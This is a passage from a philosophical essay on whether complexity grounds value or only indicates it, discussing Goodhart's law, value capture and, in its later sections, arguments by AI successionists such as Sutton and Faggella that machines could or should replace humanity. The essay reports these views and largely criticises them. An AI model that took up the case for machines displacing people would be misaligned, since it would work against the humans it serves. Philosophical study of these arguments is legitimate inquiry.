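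One answer is that Bostrom's society contains knowledge. Its computers might hold proofs of theorems that no human has proved and a correct theory of how life began. Karl Popper argued in *Objective Knowledge* (1972) that knowledge can exist without anyone who knows it. His example was books of logarithms that a computer calculates and prints, including many figures that nobody will ever look at. He thought the books still contain knowledge because someone could in principle read and understand them. A defender of Bostrom's society can add that such knowledge is worth having for its own sake. Popper's argument doesn't establish this, and the claim would apply equally to the logarithms that nobody ever looks up.

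Vidal and Delahaye would value the society's structures as well as its knowledge. On the ambitious ground thesis, nothing of final value has been lost if the society is at least as complex as ours, and replacing us with it could be an improvement. On the modest thesis, the society still has some worth, but the loss of happiness, friendship and everything else that requires a conscious being may be much greater. The modest thesis seems easier to defend, because it explains why people might hesitate to destroy the society for no reason and yet be appalled at the thought of becoming it.

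A defender of the modest thesis also has to say how the value of such structures combines. If a lifeless city has a thousandth of the value of an inhabited one, and values add, then a thousand different lifeless cities are worth as much as the inhabited one, and it would be worth giving up the inhabited one for two thousand. The defender can avoid this by holding that no amount of lifeless structure outweighs a world with people in it, or that each further structure adds less than the one before, but is then no longer trying to maximize complexity.

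## Whether the Goodhart argument assumes that complexity is not the value

In the example with 100 units of matter, the purpose-built structure's value of zero was an assumption. Someone who thinks that complexity makes things valuable would have entered 5 in the table instead, since each unit of the structure has 5 points of complexity. Turning every living system into the structure would then raise total value from 100 to 500, and the maximizer would have done very well. The example therefore seems to assume the point in dispute, which is whether complexity is itself the value.

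The complaint applies to Goodhart's law in general. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as the collapse, under optimization, of the statistical relationship between a proxy and "a goal which the optimizer intends". If someone's goal is organized complexity, the goal and the supposed proxy are the same quantity, so the relationship between them can't collapse. A bad estimate of depth could still mislead them, but they would only need a better estimate.

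Neth's argument against maximizing proxies assumes that complexity is not the value when it takes as a premise that minimizing the features a proxy omits is bad. If those features are happiness and friendship, most people will accept the premise. Someone who thinks that only complexity has final value will reject it, and a theorem can't resolve that disagreement about value.

### A reply that leaves the question open

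Goodhart's law can still matter to the dispute if we use it to find test cases. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The usual case for the ground thesis rests on admired things that are also complex, such as forests, symphonies and scientific theories.
2. The indicator thesis predicts this pattern as well as the ground thesis does, so the pattern favours neither.
3. Maximizing complexity could produce complex things without the minds, beauty or usefulness that usually come with complexity, and the theses disagree about whether such things have final value.
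4. When two theories fit the familiar cases equally well, the evidence has to come from cases where they disagree.
5. Therefore our judgements about these strange things are the relevant evidence.

None of the premises specifies what those judgements will be. A person could think carefully about a deep string that nobody will ever read, find it magnificent, and count that in favour of the ground thesis. Many people see nothing worth wanting in such a string, and for them the same argument counts against the thesis.

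Goodhart's law explains how complexity could accompany value in every natural case but stop doing so once somebody aims at complexity directly. The close match in nature therefore doesn't prove that the two are the same, but the law also doesn't establish which of them is worth having when they no longer occur together.

A defender might object that calling the string worthless simply denies the ground thesis. But Vidal and Delahaye rely on the same kind of judgement. They reject Chaisson's energy measure partly because it gives paintings no value. They also say a universal ethics should first be able to justify the values nearly all societies share, such as friendship, honesty and freedom, and the condemnation of murder and theft. If agreeing with our judgements about paintings and murder supports a theory, disagreeing with our judgements about strings should count against it.

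The fourth premise is slightly too strong, because a theory can also gain support from its simplicity. If two theories fitted every case we could think of, it would be reasonable to prefer the simpler one. Simplicity could also outweigh one or two judgements that conflict with a theory, but those judgements would still be evidence against it.

### The reverse Goodhart problem

People who worry about Goodhart's law usually expect a gap between proxy and goal to be harmful. In *The reverse Goodhart problem*, a forum post, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong asks why. Maximizing a proxy of course does no more for our real goal than maximizing the goal itself, but it doesn't follow that pushing the proxy far enough will make things worse, and for some goals it makes things better.

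Armstrong's example starts with a proxy U and a goal V that are nearly equal in familiar conditions. He then defines a second possible goal:

V′ = 2U − V

In familiar conditions V′ is also nearly equal to U. But wherever V is less than U, V′ exceeds U by the same amount. The table applies this to the purpose-built structure, with complexity as U.

| | Living systems | Purpose-built structure |
|---|---|---|
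| Complexity per unit | 1 | 5 |
| Value per unit if complexity is only an indicator | 1 | 0 |
| Value per unit if complexity is the only ground | 1 | 5 |
| Value per unit on Armstrong's reversed goal | 1 | 10 |

All three ways of assigning value agree about living systems, which were the only natural objects in the example, so studying more forests would not show which one is correct.

The reversed goal looks contrived, as commenters on the post said. One pointed out that if U is a country's GDP and V is human flourishing, then V′ is "twice GDP minus human flourishing", which is a more complicated goal. Another said that we can't draw the bullseye after taking the shot. A third accused Armstrong of begging the question by assuming that a convenient function exists. Armstrong answered that V and V′ are almost equally hard to define, because anyone who can define one can use U, which is easy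 to define, to get the other. He concluded that we expect harm because of something specific we know about human values.

Another commenter argued that a correlation in familiar conditions is not in itself a good reason to expect the same correlation in very different ones. GDP and human flourishing have no deeper connection, so we should expect an extreme pursuit of GDP to break the correlation between them. We should expect the correlation between GDP and its logarithm to survive, because the two must rise together in any possible world.

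If the indicator thesis is true, complexity and value go together because of how natural selection and learning happen to work, so they are related like GDP and flourishing. If the ambitious ground thesis is true, more complexity simply is more value, so they are related like GDP and its logarithm. We have to know which thesis is true before we can say whether the general warning applies.

Armstrong also gives a more natural case in which pursuing a proxy works well. A utilitarian who cares about average welfare might aim to help whoever is worst off. This can reduce the average for a while, for example if two people with welfare of 1 and 9 end up with 2 each. But the average can never be lower than the worst-off person's welfare, so if the welfare of the worst off keeps rising without limit, the average must eventually rise too.

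Complexity and well-being have no such mathematical connection. They might have a practical one, if nothing could be as complex as a living world or if more complex societies always had happier members. Natural selection gives some reason for hope, since it favoured only reproduction yet produced creatures who enjoy music. But it also produced malaria, so we can't assume that other unintended results will be good.

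### Accepting the strange objects

The most direct defence of the ground thesis is that the deep string really is valuable. This position is consistent, and defenders of integrated information theory similarly accepted that the grid is conscious. Common sense has been wrong before, and a moral theory would be of little use if it never corrected it.

A defender can easily say that the blockchain or an unread string has some final value, because saying so requires no sacrifice. But the ambitious thesis also implies that it would be right to replace a living world with a lifeless structure that scored 1% higher, if nothing of greater complexity would be lost later. Vidal and Delahaye don't accept every consequence of this kind, since they refuse to rank geniuses above other people.

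Accepting that the strange objects are valuable also weakens the original case for the thesis that complexity is valuable in itself. If our judgements about unread strings are mistaken, our judgements about forests and symphonies might be too, and the case relied on those judgements. A defender can reasonably reply that we know forests far better than deep strings, but then all the evidence for the thesis comes from cases that fit the indicator thesis equally well.

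### Improving the measure

A defender of complexity as value in itself can deny that the string is complex in the right way, rather than accept that it is valuable. Vidal and Delahaye allow that other conceptions of complexity, including future ones, could support a somewhat different ethics.

Neth defends this kind of revision in a different debate, about machine intelligence. When a computer passes some test of intelligence, such as playing chess well, sceptics tend to say that chess wasn't what they meant by intelligence, and their opponents accuse them of moving the goalposts. Neth thinks moving them is often right, because the test was only ever a proxy for intelligence. In the same way, logical depth might be only a proxy for organized complexity.

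Whether a revision is fair depends on the reason for it. Computer scientists had a good reason to reject Kolmogorov complexity as a measure of organization, because it is high for random noise, which isn't organized. They could see this without asking whether noise is valuable. But someone who excludes the deep string only because it seems worthless is using a judgement about value to decide what counts as complex. After enough such revisions, "complexity of the right kind" would just mean whatever is valuable, and the ground thesis would be trivially true.

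Revising the measure may also fail to remove the hardest case, Bostrom's society without conscious beings, which would score highly on any reasonable measure of complexity. A measure could exclude it by requiring consciousness, but anyone who adds that requirement needs to give a reason to think that the value comes from complexity rather than consciousness.

### Complexity as one value among several

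Judgements about the strange objects are much weaker evidence against the modest ground thesis than against the ambitious one. The modest thesis implies that an unread string has a little value, and few people can tell by reflection whether something is worth nothing or almost nothing.

The evidence for the modest thesis is weaker too. Once a theory includes happiness, knowledge and beauty, these may explain most of what we admire about minds and symphonies, which leaves less for complexity to explain. A better test would be a choice between two lifeless planets that nobody will ever visit, one covered in dust and the other full of intricate crystal caverns. If we could save only one, without sacrificing anything else, many people would choose the caverns. This gives the modest thesis some support, although anyone who pictures the caverns is also imagining their beauty.

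Giving complexity a small weight doesn't solve the modest thesis's problem with large numbers of lifeless cities. Suppose a unit of living systems has 1 point of complexity and 1 unit of other value, and each point of complexity adds w. The living unit is then worth 1 + w, and a unit of the structure with 5 points is worth 5w, so the structure is worth more if w is above a quarter. If engineers later build a structure with 101 points per unit, it will be worth more than the living systems if w is above a hundredth. However small a weight we choose, a sufficiently complex structure would outweigh everything else, unless the thesis also limits how much complexity can count.

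### Other goals have repellent maxima too

Vidal and Delahaye often answer a criticism by saying that it applies to other theories as well. For example, if critics object that we can't foresee which actions will increase complexity, Vidal and Delahaye reply that every theory that judges actions by their consequences has this problem.

Someone who thinks complexity is the only ground of value could reply that if a repellent maximum refutes their view, it seems to refute the same view about pleasure. Many people are repelled by a universe of matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible, with no friendship or achievement in it. In Neth's example, maximizing either happiness or beauty alone leaves none of the other.

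This is a good reply to a hedonist who relies on repellent maxima, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks that several things have final value, because that person expects any goal pursued alone to end badly. So the comparison may show that complexity is not unusually bad, but only by making all theories with a single goal look doubtful.

The comparison is also uneven. A universe of pleasure is good for the creatures in it, while a universe of deep strings is good for nobody. Pleasure also seems good in small amounts, since five minutes in a warm bath are worth having even though a universe full of baths might not be. Complexity can look worthless even in small amounts, as with Bennett's pull-tab. A hedonist can say that we dislike the universe of pleasure because of everything it lacks, but that doesn't explain why nobody treasures a pull-tab, since having one takes nothing away from us.

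### Judgements about extreme cases

The hardest defence to answer is that our judgement may be unreliable. People learned what to value in a world where complexity usually came with life, minds or usefulness, and they seldom had to consider it alone. Our feelings about a universe of deep strings may therefore be useless, just as proxies can fail in unfamiliar conditions.

Scott Alexander's *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life* (2018) gives reasons to take this seriously. Alexander argues that concepts, like correlated measurements, can agree in ordinary cases and diverge at the extremes. Suppose one person thinks of happiness as pleasant emotion and another as satisfaction with life. They will agree that people in Costa Rica are happier than people in North Korea, and they may agree about so many other cases that they never notice the difference. They could still disagree completely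 about an extreme case. Alexander thinks moral theories also mostly agree about ordinary life but diverge dramatically about what we should do with very powerful technology.

If this is right, many of us may have no settled view about extreme cases, and our first reaction to one could depend on how somebody describes it. But a simple calculation shows that an unreliable reaction supports the ground thesis only in unusual circumstances.

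Suppose we start with equal confidence in the two theses, and a lifeless structure then seems worthless to us. If we would react this way 90% of the time when such a structure is worthless and 30% of the time when it is valuable, our confidence in the indicator thesis should rise to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. If our reactions to extreme cases are pure noise, so that the chance of this reaction is 60% either way, our confidence should stay at 50%. The reaction would favour the ground thesis only if we were more likely to have it when the structure is valuable than when it is worthless, and a defender of the ground thesis would need a separate argument for that.

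Doubt about extreme cases also applies to the ground thesis. Its defenders start with things like forests and books and conclude that complexity is always valuable, even in objects unlike any we know. If we can't trust our judgement about such objects, we can't trust that conclusion either. The defence therefore supports only uncertainty about whether strange objects are valuable.

Some of the awkward cases aren't extreme. Pull-tabs and corpses are familiar objects of ordinary size, and simple contentment is familiar to nearly everyone. If judgements about complexity are reliable anywhere, they should be reliable in these cases.

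Uncertainty doesn't automatically protect living things. If someone gives the ambitious ground thesis a probability of p, the expected value of a unit of the 5-point structure is 5p, while a living unit is worth 1 on either thesis. Someone who simply maximizes expected value will therefore replace the living systems if p exceeds 20%. This calculation assumes that a unit of value on one thesis equals a unit on the other, and philosophers have no agreed way to make such comparisons. It also ignores the chance to learn more. If the living systems would be lost permanently but the structure could be built just as easily later, a person in doubt has a strong reason to wait.

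### Discovering a value or adopting a score

In the question-begging objection, someone sincerely values complexity. People can also come to value something sincerely because a score has taken over their thinking. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes two friends, John and Shelley, whose step counters dominated a long holiday in Europe. They skipped the opera because it meant too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily goals.

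Nguyen calls this value capture. Someone with rich or still developing values encounters a simplified version of them, often a number, which then dominates their decisions. *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes his more recent summary that "the simplified version takes over".

If John and Shelley now care about steps for their own sake, skipping the opera doesn't frustrate their goal. They could defend themselves as the objection defends the lover of complexity, by saying that steps can't be a bad proxy for steps. The defence would be correct, but it wouldn't show that steps were what made exercise worthwhile. In the same way, a person's sincere devotion to complexity shows what their goal is, but not whether complexity is valuable.

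According to Neth, value capture is harmful because maximizing a proxy eventually reduces true value. This explanation assumes that a person's richer values still determine what counts as true value after the person has stopped caring about them. That assumption seems right for John and Shelley, who would probably have enjoyed the opera and the dinners. But it would beg the question against someone who claims to have discovered that their earlier values were mistaken.

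To tell discovery from capture, we can look at how someone came to hold a value and whether they remain willing to revise it. Nguyen learned to enjoy jazz from a friend who showed him what to listen for, then found out for himself what moved him. When he took up rock climbing, he adopted the usual goal of mastering harder and harder climbs, and it made him miserable. He began looking for elegant climbs instead, and came home from his trips restored and happy. Nguyen draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who argues that we learn which goals suit us by living with them and noticing whether we become engaged or bored.

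A museum curator could test complexity by buying the most intricate works she could find for a year, then checking which of them still held her attention. If she returned only to the ones with some insight or humour, she would have learned that complexity was a rough guide to what she wanted. If she kept buying by complexity score even though the collection bored her, she would look more like John and Shelley.

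Capture can also happen without any change in what a person says they value. Nguyen describes academics who still claim to care about truth and wisdom but judge their own articles by citation counts. Likewise, the curator might praise organized complexity but choose whichever of two paintings had the larger computer file.

Nguyen doesn't think value capture is always wrong. People often choose it because a clear target motivates them. He mainly objects that ready-made values don't fit particular people and communities as well as values they have adjusted for themselves. Vidal and Delahaye, by contrast, want a standard that any intelligent being could adopt. Nguyen's objection doesn't rule out such a standard, since some values may need no adjustment. Pain, for example, seems bad for everyone, whatever their circumstances.

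In the experiment, the curator's interest or boredom is good evidence about whether complexity enriches her life, and so about whether it is part of a valuable experience. But she can't learn from it whether a deep object has value when nobody experiences it, as it would if the ground thesis were true.

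## Complexity in arguments for replacing humanity with machines

Some people hope that machines will replace humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls them "AI successionists" and opens at an invitation-only symposium about creating a "worthy successor" to our species. Brad Carson, a former member of the US Congress, disagreed with the idea at the symposium and said he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing.

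The view that complexity makes things valuable can seem to support succession. The argument would go roughly like this:

1. Complexity has increased over the history of the universe, from lifeless matter to living things, minds and human culture.
2. Value has increased with it.
3. Machines can become more complex than human beings and everything they have made.
4. If complexity keeps increasing, value will keep increasing too.
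5. Therefore a world in which more complex machines had replaced humanity would be more valuable than ours.

The most complex things have become more complex, although most organisms are still single cells. Value has plausibly increased too, if we compare a lifeless planet with one where animals enjoy their lives, but animals also brought suffering into the world. The claim about machines is a forecast, and a reasonable one if they keep building on what people and earlier machines have done.

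In the fourth premise, complexity changes from an indicator of value into a ground of it. History shows at most that complexity and value have risen together so far. If complexity is the only ground of value, they must keep rising together, but if it is only an indicator, the premise is a prediction that a pattern produced by evolution and human culture will continue when machines produce the complexity instead. The two readings are easy to confuse because the historical examples fit both.

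Even if the conclusion is true, it doesn't follow that anyone should replace humanity, because a world with both machines and people might be even more complex.

### The reasons successionists give

Vidal and Delahaye accept much of this argument but don't conclude that machines should replace us. They hold that complexity has final value and that biological and technological evolution both produce increasingly complex objects. One of their examples is the modern microprocessor, which has about a million times as many transistors as a computer made forty years earlier.

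People who welcome succession often appeal to something other than complexity. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement to advance technology as fast as possible. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a 2022 post on the newsletter of Beff Jezos (the pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon), bases this goal on thermodynamics. According to the post, matter tends to arrange itself so that it captures more free energy, the energy available to do work, and turns it into entropy. Life does this well, and intelligence helps living things find more energy to use. The post urges people to follow this "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilizations. It declares no particular allegiance to biological life and predicts that intelligence will need other materials to spread to the stars.

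The post never claims that complexity is valuable. It uses "complex" only for systems it considers too chaotic to control from above. A critical forum post, *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, summarizes the e/acc principle as favouring "ever more complex, intelligent and productive life", but the passage it quotes in support mentions only "greater and smarter civilizations".

A process can use a lot of energy without being complex. A forest fire turns free energy into entropy much faster than the living forest did, and destroys most of the forest's complexity. In the discussion of *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, the critic adds that black holes produce far more entropy than life does on the scale of the universe, so under a morality based on entropy, we should make black holes. Jezos could reply that e/acc wants civilizations to turn energy into "utility",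 not merely entropy. But then we need to know what counts as utility and for whom, which we can't learn from thermodynamics.

The appeal to the will of the universe also has the gap Moore found in Spencer's argument from "more evolved" to "better". A commenter on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagined a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that the nutrients in her body return to the ecosystem. The doctor may be right about where the nutrients will go, but that is no reason to let her die.

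The same post tells readers not to worry about "zombie" intelligences, which would be clever but feel nothing, because conscious ones would have an evolutionary advantage over them. This treats intelligence as a sign of consciousness. The claim may be correct, but the post offers no evidence for it, and in Bostrom's scenario of a society without conscious beings, competition favors the intelligences that feel nothing.

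Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error, appeals mainly to inevitability. The abstract of his talk *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026) says that we can view AI as "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe", and that we should then embrace it with courage and pride. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports his prediction that the outcome would be an "unalloyed good". Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that the machines may "displace us from existence".

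In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton explained why he thinks succession is inevitable. He said that humanity has no common government that could decide against it, that researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will end up with the most resources and power. He also described a sequence from dust to stars, planets, life, and now machines that people design. This resembles the first premise of the argument from complexity, but Sutton emphasizes the change from things that copy themselves to things that somebody designs.

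Inevitability doesn't make an outcome good. The Sun will eventually become too bright for anything to live on Earth, which is also a step in the development of the universe, but few people would embrace it with pride. Sutton's argument needs a further premise, that the next step will be better than the last one. Even if succession is inevitable, people may be able to influence what the machines are like, so they still need to know which kinds would be worth having.

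Sutton also makes a moral argument. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he thinks it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. This is a good reason to treat machines well if they have interests of their own. But freeing them wouldn't by itself require us to disappear, just as freeing human slaves didn't require their former owners to die out.

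The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella promotes the idea of a "worthy successor" to humanity. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* repeats his remark to the *Wall Street Journal* that moral value will not always reside in creatures with opposable thumbs. In January 2026 he and the journalist Robert Wright (2026) discussed whether it matters if AI is sentient, and which two traits a worthy successor should have. Faggella usually names consciousness and what he calls autopoiesis, the ability to sustain oneself and keep developing new powers. In Faggella's interview *If They’re Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, the cosmologist Martin Rees also makes consciousness the condition for giving way to machines.

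A being that kept developing new powers would probably become more complex. But it would meet Faggella's condition just as well if it could gain the same powers through a simpler design, so complexity would be at most a sign of what he wants.

### If complexity is only an indicator

According to the indicator thesis, a machine's great complexity is some evidence that its existence is valuable. It is weaker evidence than the same complexity would be in an animal, because machines develop under different pressures. Animals protect their injuries because they feel pain, but an engineer can program a robot to pull its arm back whenever a sensor detects too much force, without knowing whether the robot feels anything.

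A language model learns to produce text from enormous amounts of human writing, and it may be very deep simply because that writing is, which the slow growth law allows. Its depth would then be evidence of the long history of the people who wrote the text, much as a pull-tab's depth is evidence of the civilization that made it. We would learn little from that depth about whether the model has a life of its own. The same is true of the model's descriptions of love and grief, which it could have learned from people who felt both.

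None of this rules out conscious machines. Natural selection produced consciousness without anyone intending it, so engineers might also produce it by accident, or they might set out to create it. But to judge whether the machines have experiences, projects or relationships worth having, an observer would need better evidence than their complexity.

Scott Alexander writes in his blog post *Should The Future Be Human?* that he would be more willing to accept AIs as humanity's successors if they were conscious and were clearly many distinct individuals. He also looks for art, science, philosophy and curiosity, but points out that some of these would arise from almost any goal. Even a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would study physics to build better factories.

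Science is a poor sign that a successor shares our curiosity, because we would expect both good and terrible successors to make great scientific achievements. Music might be a better sign, since a paperclip maximizer has no obvious use for it. But once people use music as a test, a machine could compose it just to pass.

A mistake would also be unusually hard to correct. If machines that felt nothing replaced everyone, nobody would be left to regret it.

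### If complexity is a ground of value

On the ground thesis, the end of humanity would still be a great loss. Vidal and Delahaye say that anything that hurts a person by damaging their "structural richness" is bad, and the first of their three imperatives is to preserve existing complexity. Their reasoning about the last copy of a book applies here too, because there are billions of people but only one human species. The machines would have to be complex enough to make up for all that people are and would have gone on to create.

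Machines would gain very little by taking our planet. The Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's light, so they could use nearly all the rest and leave us alone. If the goal is to maximize the depth of everything taken together, the Earth is probably worth much more as it is, with the only known record of biological evolution, than as one more site for machines like those elsewhere. Someone who adds up the complexity of separate objects might still convert it if a tonne of machinery scored higher than a tonne of forest.

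However, the duty to preserve has limits. Vidal and Delahaye grant that losing an old structure is less serious if its function survives. Better telescopes have replaced Galileo's design, and nobody misses computers built from vacuum tubes. A successionist could argue that losing humanity would likewise be less serious, because machines will do our thinking better than we did.

This comparison assumes that people, like telescopes, exist to perform a function. We want a telescope to show us distant objects, so a better one is a good replacement. But if a man's wife died, he wouldn't regard a wittier and more helpful companion as an improved version of her.

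Vidal and Delahaye also accept that preserving complexity may sometimes matter less than increasing it. They say this about the treatment of murderers, but the principle is general. If replacing humanity increased complexity enough, that increase could outweigh the duty to preserve us.

An archive might even satisfy that duty. Suppose the machines recorded every genome, every book and the detailed structure of every living person's brain, then let humanity die out and kept the files in a vault. If only the depth of the whole counts, very little would be lost, because the files are copies. A defender of the ground thesis could object that files can't produce new books or ideas. But the machines could, so the total might keep growing.

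Most people would think the archive had preserved almost nothing that mattered. The modest ground thesis can explain this, because on that thesis happiness and friendship also have value, and the files contain neither. The ambitious thesis can explain it only if its defenders find some important complexity that a complete record of a person would leave out.

### Successors whose lives go well

A successionist can give up the argument from complexity. Suppose the machines were conscious, enjoyed their lives, cared about one another and delighted in what they discovered. Anyone who thinks that happiness, friendship and knowledge have final value should agree that these machines' lives would have it too, whether the machines were more complex than we are or much simpler. The distinction between an indicator and a ground of value does not refute this view, which doesn't rely on complexity.

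Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, propose succession only as a last resort, whereas Sutton welcomes it as progress. They argue that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings, and that we should protect humanity from extinction. But if climate change or an incurable virus were about to destroy us, they think a successor might preserve that value and pass it on.

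Futurism objects that successionists treat humanity as an expendable stepping stone while assuming that intelligent, conscious beings have an important place in the universe. These claims are compatible, because someone can think it matters enormously that conscious beings exist without caring which species they belong to. The objection is stronger against people who infer our importance from cosmic evolution, since if humans don't matter to the universe, their successors presumably don't either.

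Other critics reject the assumption that we should choose whichever future contains the most value. *Why I am not a successionist* expresses a preference for a future in which our actual descendants slowly settle other planets, even if an AI successor would produce more total good. Similarly, many parents wouldn't exchange their children for happier or more talented ones. The essay makes an exception if human extinction is nearly inevitable, in which case it may make sense to try to build a worthy successor.

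A comment on *Alignment and succession*, another forum post, argues that anyone who says what makes things valuable must accept that replacing humans could turn out to be best. This is a problem for theories based on happiness as well as complexity, because some other being could always have more of either. It is less of a problem for people who think we may give special weight to our own families and species. But they have to say how much weight, since a preference for our own kind could also excuse great cruelty to machines that can suffer.

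How machines replaced us would also matter. They might kill everyone alive, or people might choose over many generations to have fewer children and leave more of the world to machines. Both could end with the same happy civilization, but the killing would wrong billions of people, however good the lives that came afterwards. A successionist can accept this and support only a gradual change that people freely choose.
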